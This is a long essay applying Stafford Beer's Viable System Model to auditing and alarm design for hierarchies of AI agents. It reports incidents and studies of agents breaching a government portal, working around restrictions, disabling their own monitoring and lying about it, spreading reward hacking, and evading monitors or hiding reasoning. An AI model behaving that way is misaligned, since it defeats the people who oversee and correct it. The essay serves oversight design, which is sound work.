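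Each manager treats its units as black boxes. Beer told the seminar that when a manager and a unit are in balance, the only message between them is "I'm OK". This saves a great deal of reading, since a lead can report on 20,000 decisions a day with that message. But a lead can also send it without having looked at its supervisors.

Beer also said that the series always ends in people, because "you don't have organisations of computers". An agent hierarchy breaks this rule. Soldiers at the bottom of an army may complain, desert or write home about what they have seen, but the refund operation has only more agents at the bottom, so people can learn about the work only through channels that somebody built.

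### The law of cohesion

In the 1989 glossary, Beer stated his law of cohesion, under which the variety of the units that System Three at one level can reach must equal the variety that the managements inside those units put out. This must hold for every pair of adjacent levels. In other words, managers can deal with only as much of what happens below as the managers below pass up to them.

The law is meant to secure both the unity of the whole and the freedom of its parts. Beer applied it to acquisitions, where the buyer always promises, often sincerely, to respect the new subsidiary's autonomy. He called the promise poppycock, because connecting the subsidiary's management to the buyer's inevitably uses up some of the subsidiary's variety.

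In the running example, people split their 400 daily readings evenly between audits and approvals, so each lead can refer 20 cases a day to them. If each lead refers 50, people will approve most of the cases unread. If the leads refer none, people will have time to spare but no influence on difficult cases.

The words "every pair" matter because an overload at one joint may not show at the next. Suppose a lead can examine 500 referrals a day but receives 100 from each of its ten supervisors. It clears half unexamined and still refers exactly 20 to people, so the system looks well balanced to them. Overseers should compare the number of referrals with the capacity to examine them at each of the 111 joints. As with the First Axiom, nobody can measure the varieties themselves, so these counts are only a substitute.

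### Audits that skip levels

If each level audits only the next one down, people inspect the 10 leads and never a worker. They can read 20 records a day from each lead, including its instructions, its approvals and its audits of supervisors. From these they could tell if a lead was approving everything, but they would not learn that a supervisor had invented its audit results unless the lead had caught it.

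Beer's writing leaves room for audits that reach further down. He held that a manager need not enter a black box to understand the function it performs, but understanding its function doesn't show whether its reports are true. In the 1985 workbook, Beer drew the audit loop to the processes themselves, and his auditor of electric motors tested the motors, regardless of how many managers stood in between. A skip-level audit, in which people read workers' records directly, fits this idea. It need not weaken the lead if people send it their findings and let it make the correction.

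An alternative is to use AI auditors, which can read every decision. Suppose 200 of the day's 200,000 decisions are faulty. The AI auditors catch 160 of these but always miss the other 40, which involve a kind of doctored photograph they accept as genuine. They also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the sound decisions, so people receive about 2,160 flagged cases a day but can read only 200. The table assumes that people recognise every fault they read.

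| Arrangement | Extra AI readings a day | Faults people see a day, on average | Time for a 95 per cent chance that people see a doctored photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read 200 random worker decisions | None | 0.2 | About 75 days |
| AI auditors read everything, people read 200 flagged cases | 200,000 | 15 | Never |
| AI auditors read everything, people read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged cases | 200,000 | 7 | About 150 days |

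All three arrangements take the same amount of human time. AI auditors add to the computing bill and let people see far more faults, but people who read only flagged cases will never learn about faults the auditors cannot recognise. The mix is best for most purposes, although its five-month wait is long. Planting customer-reported faults among the AI auditors' cases can shorten the wait.

Using a different model for the auditors helps less than one might expect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a test of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

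People can also draw some of their random cases from those a supervisor has already audited and passed. When they read one of these cases, they check both the worker's decision and the supervisor's audit.

### Delay and loss on the way up

With a 24-hour time-out at each of the three agent levels, an alarm takes 72 hours to reach a person. Beer said he had worked with 11 levels in Chile, and with the same time-out at each, an alarm would take 11 days. Overseers can avoid this delay by setting the total time limit first and dividing it among the levels. If a person must know within 12 hours, the worker might get six hours, the supervisor four and the lead two. The clock would start at the first abnormal reading and would not restart at each level.

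Real alarms can also get lost. If the supervisor and the lead each pass on 90 per cent of a worker's real alarms, 81 per cent arrive. With ten such steps, only 35 per cent would arrive. For 99 per cent to arrive through two steps, each step would have to pass on about 99.5 per cent, which is hard for agents that must also stop false alarms.

A direct line from the worker to a person avoids both problems but brings all the false alarms with it. It is worth having when

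false alarms per real alarm < harm avoided per real alarm / cost of one false alarm

Suppose a worker starts to pay every request, up to its limit of £4,000 a day, and treat all of that money as lost. If the alarm climbs through the levels, 81 per cent of the time a person hears after three days, by which point the loss is £12,000. In the other 19 per cent of cases, suppose the fault comes to light in some other way after ten days and £40,000. The average loss is

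0.81 × £12,000 + 0.19 × £40,000 = £17,320

A direct line that led to an immediate stop would save nearly all of this. If looking at a false alarm costs £5 of someone's time, the line pays for itself with up to about 3,460 false alarms for each real one. If each false alarm needs a full investigation costing £100, the limit falls to 173 false alarms. At the earlier rate of nearly 1,000 false alarms for each real emergency, a quick look at every alarm is worthwhile but a full investigation of each is not.

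For a fault that costs £10 a day, the same calculation gives an average loss of about £43, so spending £5 to look into each alarm is worthwhile only if there are fewer than nine false alarms per real one. The agents should handle such faults themselves. At the other extreme, even a direct alarm may come too late to stop an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's account, so the system should block such actions until a person approves them.

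The direct line gives people the early knowledge that CORFO's staff had in Chile, and also the temptation to interfere. One safeguard is to let the person on duty stop a worker's payments but not rewrite the worker's instructions. The supervisor would keep that job until its time-out ends.

The order to stop can also get lost on its way back down. Reid and colleagues describe how shutting down a supervisor agent can leave the agents it started running with nobody in charge. In the running example, stopping one lead means stopping 110 other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent below, and that each agent have a time limit after which it stops even if no order reaches it.

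### Harms that appear only in the total

A system can do harm even when every unit in it passes its own checks. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), of the AI laboratory at the Spanish bank Santander, show how this could happen in lending in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They cite Beer's model as one reason to monitor a population of agents as a whole.

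Their example has two groups of loan applicants who are equally likely to repay. Applicants in one group have short credit records, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. Each lending program marks down uncertain estimates:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

In the simulation, average creditworthiness is 0.5 in both groups, but uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long records and 0.65 for people with short ones. Caution starts at about 0.3, which gives average scores of 0.41 for people with long records and about 0.31 for those with short ones. If caution rises to 1, these averages fall to 0.20 and −0.15, so the difference between the groups more than triples. The check on each program tests only whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every program passes it every time.

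de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such programs, which all grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses. Over 400 steps, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, and no program failed its check. In a second version, a monitor measured the gap across all the programs. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of them and pushed the rest of the system back in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

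The simulation shows that such a harm is possible, but gives little indication of how common it is. Once rising caution penalises uncertainty, the gap grows as a mathematical consequence. The monitor also succeeded partly because the simulation let it read the true gap directly and act on it at once. A real bank might not know who belongs to which group, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues did not estimate what the corrections would cost it.

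Beer's general answer to this problem was that a higher level is not the sum of the levels below it. His example in the seminar was an insurance company with businesses in Canada, the United States, England and Hong Kong. The Canadian managers might consider another office in Saskatchewan, but none of the four local managements would ask whether the company should open in Borneo. Combining everything they know about the outside world would still leave that question out. He had seen companies make this mistake with research, assuming they had covered the field because every division had its own laboratory. Each level therefore needs its own view of the whole it manages, as well as reports from its units.

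Suppose that a fifth of the refund agents' customers live in the countryside, where couriers' photographs are often blurred. At first, workers refuse 30 per cent of requests in both the countryside and towns. Then a new rule requires them to be stricter with blurred photographs, and another rule is made more generous. Refusals rise to 50 per cent in the countryside and fall to 25 per cent in towns. Anyone who audits a single refusal will find that the worker followed the rules. The overall refusal rate is still 30 per cent, since 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30.

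People can find this gap only by counting refusals separately for the two groups. Counting takes much less work than reading, and it can cover all 200,000 decisions. A random sample of 200 would include about 40 rural customers, too few to reveal a gap of 5 points, but the gap would be unmistakable in a full day's records. The count should use data from the payment system and customers' addresses, which the workers do not write.

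Someone has to choose the groups in advance. Beer held that any system belongs to many chains of larger systems, so the hierarchy of leads and supervisors is only one way to divide the work. Overseers can also compare regions, couriers, products and versions of the underlying model. The customers who suffer may be spread so thinly over the 100 teams that no supervisor could notice them.

A broader monitor compares the overall mix of decisions with the mix that overseers expect. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a score that equals 1 when the two mixes match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. If overseers expect workers to pay 60 per cent of requests, refuse 30 and refer 10, but the workers start to refuse 20 and refer 20, the score falls only to about 0.98, so the alarm limit has to be tight. In a simulation of gradual drift, the score gave a median warning of 65 steps before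 a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. But the researchers started the drift among permitted actions, which favours their score. If the score tracked only the overall mix, it would also stay at 1 throughout the change in rural refusals.

Other harms arise from interactions between agents and don't show up in any total. Reid and colleagues describe four agents from several companies organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent's next step looked reasonable given the file. Cheating can spread between agents in similar ways.

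For this reason, Reid and colleagues want organisations to test each agent and also to test, before use, how the assembled system handles corrupted messages and missing agents. In the refund operation, a tester might put one false note about a courier into the workers' shared records and count how many teams act on it.

### Who audits the auditors

An auditor that nobody checks is one more black box that reports "I'm OK", so each auditor needs another to check it. This chain of checks can end with people because there are fewer auditors at each step. People can re-read one audit a week from each of the 100 supervisors and one a day from each of the 10 leads using about 24 of their 200 daily audit readings.

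Human auditors also need checks. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many planted faults reviewers catch in their normal work with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. A large difference means the reviewers have too much to read. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished case, including where somebody could have stepped in, and scoring their answers.

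Banks deal with the rest of the problem by dividing responsibility among three groups, called the three lines of defence. In the version that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose, the first group runs the agents and answers for what happens to customers. The second sets the risk policy and challenges the first group's figures. The third, internal audit, tests whether the controls work but takes no part in changing them, because it would then be auditing its own decisions. Each harm in the total also needs a named person who answers for it. Otherwise, all ten leads could show they had kept to their limits, and nobody would have to do anything about the rural customers.

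### Which functions people have to keep

Beer's five functions give overseers a way to decide what they can hand over.

| Function | What agents can do | What people have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| System One | Decide refunds | A small share of cases, for practice |
| System Two | Run the shared queue | The ability to read and change its rules |
| System Three | Divide the work and correct the teams | Choosing audits, stopping agents and raising limits |
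| System Four | Collect news and make forecasts | Some outside information that the agents did not select |
| System Five | Draft options and point out conflicts | The purpose, the forbidden actions and the final decision |

System Five is the clearest case. Beer thought that it alone gives a system its identity, and an organisation whose agents set its purpose is no longer under human direction, however many people read the reports. But people can hold System Five in name only. Under Beer's third axiom of management, System Five's variety equals whatever Systems Three and Four leave unsettled after balancing each other. If agents run both and always send up one agreed recommendation, people have nothing left to settle and will sign what they receive. People should therefore ask to see the disagreement. An agent concerned with today's costs and another concerned with next year's customers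 should both report to people before the agents compromise.

The audit is the most important part of System Three for people to keep, because an agent that chooses which cases they read can determine what they believe about everything else. People also need the power to stop agents without going through the lead. Raising agents' limits should be left to people too. If agents could promote one another for good results, the limits would loosen fastest for those that had learned to produce good-looking figures. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would let a violation reduce an agent's authority immediately, but would require any increase to have documented human approval, a time limit and a later review.

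The practice cases in the first row of the table matter because people who never decide a refund gradually lose the ability to judge one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring overseers' skill before automation begins, then giving them regular exercises on realistic cases and a minimum amount of real work. In the running example, people could decide 20 randomly chosen requests a day from scratch and compare their answers with what a worker would have done. This would take more time than 20 readings, but it would also serve as an audit.

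The workload also has to stay within what people can handle. If referrals exceed the 200 that people can examine in a day, Reid and colleagues would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. A company under pressure will be tempted to let reviewers approve referrals faster instead. There would still be a person at every point where the policy requires one, but the agents would in effect be making the decisions.

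## What audits and alarms have caught among AI agents

Beer modelled the organisation on the body, but in *Brain* he admitted that the model has a weakness, because the units of an organisation are "self-conscious". If the heart had a little mind of its own, he wrote, it might ask whether the body was behaving so badly that the heart would end up with coronary thrombosis, and it would soon suspect the liver and kidneys of treachery. He had seen the heads of divisions do much the same. They knew that other divisions might gain if theirs closed, so they became aggressive when they should have cooperated. Beer still thought the best answer was to let them take part in running the whole organisation.

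An AI agent may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas an electric motor has the same fault whether or not anyone tests it. The agent does not have to be conscious to cause this difficulty. It only has to take account of the system that checks it, for example by noticing that an auditor will read its messages or that a supervisor accepted a shortcut from another agent.

### Agents built on Beer's model

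Tim Kellogg's *Viable Systems* (January 2026) describes two AI agents in Beer's terms. Strix runs experiments on language models while Kellogg sleeps, and Lumen writes software at his workplace. Kellogg built Strix before he learned of Beer's model, and later found he could sort Strix's parts into the five systems. Its tools are System One. A lock that makes messages wait their turn belongs to System Two, spending limits and a list of priorities to System Three, scans of outside news to System Four, and a written set of values to System Five.

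Kellogg had trouble with alarm signals in Strix and had not yet tried them in Lumen. His main attempt was a pleasure signal he called "synthetic dopamine". Strix records its successes in a file, and the software copies the last seven days of entries into its memory. Because Strix both writes and receives this signal, it could begin to count trivial results as successes without anyone else noticing. Another mechanism is closer to Beer's alarm. After every message Strix sends, a separate agent checks for bad habits, such as idle questions that prolong a conversation, and tells Strix if it finds one. But the mechanism has no time-out after which it alerts a person if the habit continues.

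Kellogg's scheme has no sporadic audit, although he does something similar when he reads the agents' logs. He observed that the logs show whether an agent described as honest in its memory really is. He published no measurements, so his view that such agents are far better than ordinary chatbots rests on his own experience with two agents.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, proposed a scheme for large companies. It uses control theory for single agents, the study of complex systems for groups of agents, cybernetics for the people who supervise them, and the methods of running large computer services for the whole fleet. From Beer they took the alarm channel, in the form of severe alerts that skip every tier of staff and go straight to an accountable executive. They also turned Ashby's law into a condition for deployment:

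human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

The gain is the factor by which sorting, summaries and escalation multiply what people can handle. In the running example, the gain has to be 500 if each decision counts equally. Telukunta and colleagues want the condition to hold at the busiest moment and would block any deployment that fails it. They concede that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate, so a company would have the same difficulty as with Beer's First Axiom.

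They also noticed that making agents easier to deploy makes them harder to oversee. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might affect each other. Doubling the agents to 2,000 roughly quadruples the pairs, to almost two million.

Telukunta and colleagues tested parts of their argument on public records. They classified 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that 82 per cent involved more than one of their four layers. Weaknesses in human supervision played a part in 69 per cent. None of the 22 software tools they examined fully monitored the interactions between agents. None of 35 published company deployments showed any such monitoring, though the researchers assumed that a company lacked whatever it had not described. They did not test whether alerts that skip tiers reach anyone sooner. Their list of controls includes audit trails and drills but no surprise inspections,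 so a company that followed it could have alarms but no audit, as Chile did.

Their method also provides some evidence about auditors that share a model. One AI model read 363 candidate cases twice, under differently worded instructions. After the lead researcher settled the disagreements, 50 incidents remained. A model from another company then read the same cases, and settling the new disagreements raised the total to 62. The first model's two readings had left out nearly a fifth of the final list. Most of the disagreements were about whether a system was autonomous enough to count, which is more a matter of judgement than of overlooked facts, but auditors have to make such judgements too.

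### Checks at a single moment

Janssen (2026), cited by Telukunta and colleagues, argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* against relying on a one-off audit as the only form of oversight. Applying Ashby's law, he considers such an audit "in the wrong class" for the task because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. He presents this as an application of the law, not a proof. It is a good objection to an annual certificate, but a weaker one to Beer's audit, which recurs at irregular times and is one of six channels.

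Janssen's main argument is that a record of agents' actions may not show what an auditor needs to know. In his example, one agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed. The auditor needs to know whether information from the documents reached the traders, but the log shows only that both actions happened. To answer the auditor's question, the log would have to label the documents as confidential and trace where the contents of each message came from.

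The refund agents could have a similar gap. Suppose a supervisor agent approves a £600 refund an hour after the overseers withdraw its right to approve anything above £500. A log of approvals would look normal unless it also recorded what the supervisor was allowed to do at the time. Janssen planned to give three panels of experts progressively richer records and compare their answers, but he has not reported any results. He also warns that a record can meet his conditions and still be false.

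Public bodies often have checks that start only when somebody asks for them. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies, all recruited through a course that Schmitz coordinated. Project teams consulted data protection or security units at particular events, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data. Once the teams had approval, oversight largely stopped. Some teams cut back their plans before these units saw them.

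Schmitz and colleagues doubt that event-triggered oversight can work for agents, because agents would produce far more events than a separate unit could discuss. They would have the departments that use the agents oversee them continuously, but think a specialist unit could still carry out occasional audits. The officials interviewed were describing existing digital projects, so the interviews cannot show how well this arrangement would work. The doubt is about requests for approval, and applies less to an alarm channel with filters and time-outs.

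### How three faults came to light

In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's account and press reports.

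| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets in | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach | About 60 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
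| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

After a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI audited its earlier training and evaluation activity and found the breach. The audit worked because the records still existed, but it came about two months too late to stop anything.

OpenAI then took almost four weeks to tell the Australian government. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account first, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An alarm in Beer's sense is sent without waiting for an explanation, and a one-sentence warning in August would have been enough for the agency to start checking its own systems.

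The delays continued in Canberra, where staff checked the inbox once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries there. Beer wrote that explosions and takeover bids get managers out of bed, but that lesser alarms in companies and governments "may take months to become active". The thresholds are so high that people act only when the emergency is nearly over. He wanted organisations to prepare a separate set of crisis procedures, like the red alert that changes how a health service works during an epidemic. For a company whose agents can reach other people's systems, these procedures should include emergency contacts and name someone who may call them before the investigation is finished.

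Another agent's mistake took about two months to come out. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had ended up in a spam folder, which limited the harm but also gave the police little reason to complain, whereas a customer who doesn't get a refund will usually write in.

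Anthropic disclosed this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This suggests a useful alarm, in which a program counts an agent's blocked actions and alerts a person when the agent tries another route to the same end. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In Beer's terms, it moved a red line after finding that its agents had crossed it.

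The third case is a pair of recent incidents, described by OpenAI, in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Whatever its motive, an agent that can change its own monitoring can prevent people from hearing about anything else it does. A regular test signal would reveal a monitor that the agent has switched off, but perhaps not one that it has weakened. To catch a weakened monitor, overseers need to run drills and compare the monitor's settings with a copy the agent cannot reach. The false denial also shows why auditors cannot rely on interviewing the agent, since its answer is another report from the unit they are auditing.

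### Cheating that spreads

Several of the calculations for audits and alarms assume that one agent's fault does not cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible, so any agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

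When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

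Vaid then varied what the agents saw. The results below come from three experiments, so only large differences between them mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
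| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it read, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The rejected code remained in the record, where other agents saw a method that passed the test. The audit note came too late for most agents, as did a warning that arrived after the cheat had been accepted.

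In the largest experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any work as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the habit did not always last.

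Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Behavior also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

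If cheating spreads among the refund workers, the main change is that overseers have to respond faster. Suppose one worker starts to get all of its 200 daily decisions wrong, and auditors read 400 random decisions a day. If the habit stays with that worker, the auditors have the same 95 per cent chance as in the earlier audit example of finding it by the eighth day, after about 1,500 faulty decisions. If the number of workers with the habit doubles every day, the auditors have a 94 per cent chance of finding it by the end of the third day, after 1,400. The damage before discovery is about the same because a fault that spreads is easier to find. But if overseers take two more days to act, the lone worker makes 400 more faulty decisions, while the workers in the spreading case make 4,800 more.

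Auditors who find one agent cheating should next read the work of the agents that could see the cheating. In Vaid's networks, those agents were 22 times as likely to cheat as the rest. Correcting only the first worker would leave its example in the shared record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and sending out honest agents' warnings before then. For the refund workers, this means keeping a supervisor's approvals out of the shared notes until somebody has checked them. Overseers also have to hide any faults they plant to test the auditors, since a worker might copy them.

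Alarms are also harder to interpret when faults spread between agents. When many agents go outside their limits on the same day, the most obvious cause is a change to their shared instructions, but they may instead have learned the fault from one another. In that case, undoing the change will not help.

### Whether agents report one another

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured how often an agent that sees another one cheat raises an alarm on its own judgement. They ran 420 teams of three agents, using seven models, on programming tasks with a contradictory test. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did it. They told half of all the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

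In teams with the cheating member, 31 per cent of agents told about the auditor mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29 per cent of agents without the auditor. That difference could easily be chance. Reporting varied much more between models. Two Claude models reported the cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of cases, and the other five in 20 per cent at most. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so it had nothing to report. Gemini 3.6 Flash opened the chat in 96 per cent of cases but rarely reported anything.

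Fewer agents cheated when the scripted member said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why (56 per cent) than when it said nothing (63 per cent). Reports that other workers can read may therefore reduce cheating even before a person responds.

Training may make agents less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists that all earned the same reward. Throughout training, no agent joined a simulated cyberattack or took control from humans, and at least 99 per cent of the engineer agents refused to sign a doctored safety report. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell a human what was happening. In the safety report scenario, reporting fell and then recovered.

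Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in the training rewarded it, but they did not test this. The decline is worrying for an alarm channel even if every agent refuses to take part. A refund worker that declines to join a fraud but tells nobody leaves any willing worker free to commit it. Overseers who test their agents should therefore score refusing and reporting separately.

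*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving agents a bounty when an overseer confirms their suspicions, and letting their reports trigger audits. The design has no experiment behind it. If false reports carry no penalty, an agent seeking bounties does best by reporting everything. With a bounty *b* and a penalty *c* for a false report, it gains on average by reporting whenever it thinks the probability of misconduct is above c/(b + c). A bounty of 9 points and a penalty of 1 would set that threshold at 10 per cent. Overseers who receive too many false reports could raise the penalty, provided that the agents respond to points and whoever confirms the reports can recognise the misconduct.

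### Agents that know someone is watching

In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the notice about the auditor also affected what agents posted in the team chat. The agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks there, and the researchers expected monitoring to make them more obedient. Instead, the share that posted about their tasks rose from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of the posts pointed out the contradictory test, and some were addressed to the team lead. The agents may have thought somebody would listen if the chat was monitored, in which case they broke a rule to raise an alarm.

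Cheating was also somewhat less common in the monitored teams. Among agents with a cheating teammate, the rate was 62 per cent with monitoring and 70 per cent without. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it gives overseers a reason to check whether their own audits change the behaviour they measure. They could tell a random half of the refund workers about an audit, inspect both halves equally, and compare the error rates. If the informed half makes far fewer errors, announced audits underestimate the error rate for the rest of the year.

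Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so auditors can read something like an agent's thoughts, an advantage school inspectors never had with teachers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this advantage is shrinking. The newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests where models were told to escape weak restrictions, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

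Overseers can also damage this evidence themselves. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and detected cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Keeping at least one audit method out of training is therefore safer. The courier's records and calls to customers will remain useful for checking the refund agents even if the agents' written reasoning no longer explains their decisions.

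### Auditors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

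| | Beer's audit | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls the auditors in | System Three, which manages the unit | The company under inspection | The company under inspection |
| What they can see | The work itself, in detail | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within an agreed scope |
| Who can change the report | Nobody in the unit | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

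Employee-like access fits Beer's idea well, because auditors can inspect the work directly without waiting for the company's summary. An agreed scope fits less well, since the company knows in advance where they will look. A faulty monitoring system just outside the scope might go unexamined for as long as the agreement lasts.

The bigger difference is that METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change. In Beer's terms, the company is a unit of a larger system, and that system's management should send the auditors. Here the company invited its own auditors, and it could presumably stop inviting them.

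The rights to redact and delay also matter more for some findings than others. A company has good reason to remove a password or a customer's name from a report. Delaying a general assessment of its methods does little harm, but a warning about an agent active in someone else's system may be useless a month later. The agreements would be closer to Beer's design if evaluators could send such warnings immediately to a named authority outside the company, and if published reports marked the company's redactions.

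## What the design leaves out: contested aims, ignored alarms and slow change

An audit in Beer's model compares the work with a policy, and an alarm compares it with a threshold, so both can work perfectly while the policy itself does harm. Similarly, an evaluator inside an AI company can find out whether the company's agents serve its aims, but not whether those aims are right.

### Who sets the aims

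Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, raised this objection to Beer's work in Chile in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981). He borrowed Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which helps people decide what ought to be. As Thomas describes the argument, Ulrich thought the model explained how an organisation keeps itself stable but did not help people choose its goals. Such an organisation regulates itself in pursuit of goals that someone else has chosen. Ulrich took the goal in Chile to be efficient production. In his view, the system helped workers become better tools of industry, and he called the result close to "managerial fascism".

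He also thought the alarms undermined the autonomy Beer had promised. Beckford (1993), in a doctoral thesis on the model, gives the example of plant managers who judge an alarm unimportant. The alarm still goes to higher levels of management, and in theory the president could end up making a decision for one factory. Ulrich expected a struggle over who chose the measurements, because that person would control the system. Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, reports his further point that managers in a less automated system would learn which signals to pass on and could protect the people below them from vindictive superiors. Losing that protection is a real drawback of automatic alarms, but the same discretion would also let managers hide a unit's faults from reasonable superiors.

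Beer's 1983 reply discussed Allende's remark that System Five was the people. In the 1989 paper, Beer conceded that deciding who belongs to System Five is "a profoundly difficult job". Shareholders, employees, customers and tax officials would all give different answers if asked what business they were in. The worst confusion of his career was over the purpose of a health system. He argued that the model made such disagreements explicit but did not cause them, and that anyone who found a system oppressive could leave it.

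Few Chileans could leave Chile the way an employee can sometimes leave a firm. Allende's remark also gave the people no means of control, and any president can claim to embody them. Beer saw this danger and wrote that a gang of thugs might take over the presidency, as happened in 1973. The satisfaction dials he proposed would have let citizens react to a policy but not propose one.

Pickering defends Beer against critics who read the levels of the model as a chain of command. Beer meant adjacent levels to veto each other's plans until they found one that both could accept. But Pickering concedes that someone could easily switch off the lower level's veto, and that Beer does not seem to have expected new goals to come from below.

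Thomas answers Ulrich by separating three parts of freedom: whether people can get what they choose, how wide their choice is, and who sets its limits. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. For these people, higher production meant a wider choice. This is a good answer to the complaint about efficiency, but Ulrich's main concern was who set the limits, and more food does not give a worker a say in setting them. On power, Thomas turns to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the question "Who should rule?" with "How can citizens get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed?"

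Popper's question is easier to build into an organisation. In the running example, the online shop's customers care how its agents decide refunds but have no place in its System Five. The shop could give a customers' panel the right to order an audit and to suspend a rule until someone has reviewed it. A regulator could have the power to remove the executives who set the policy.

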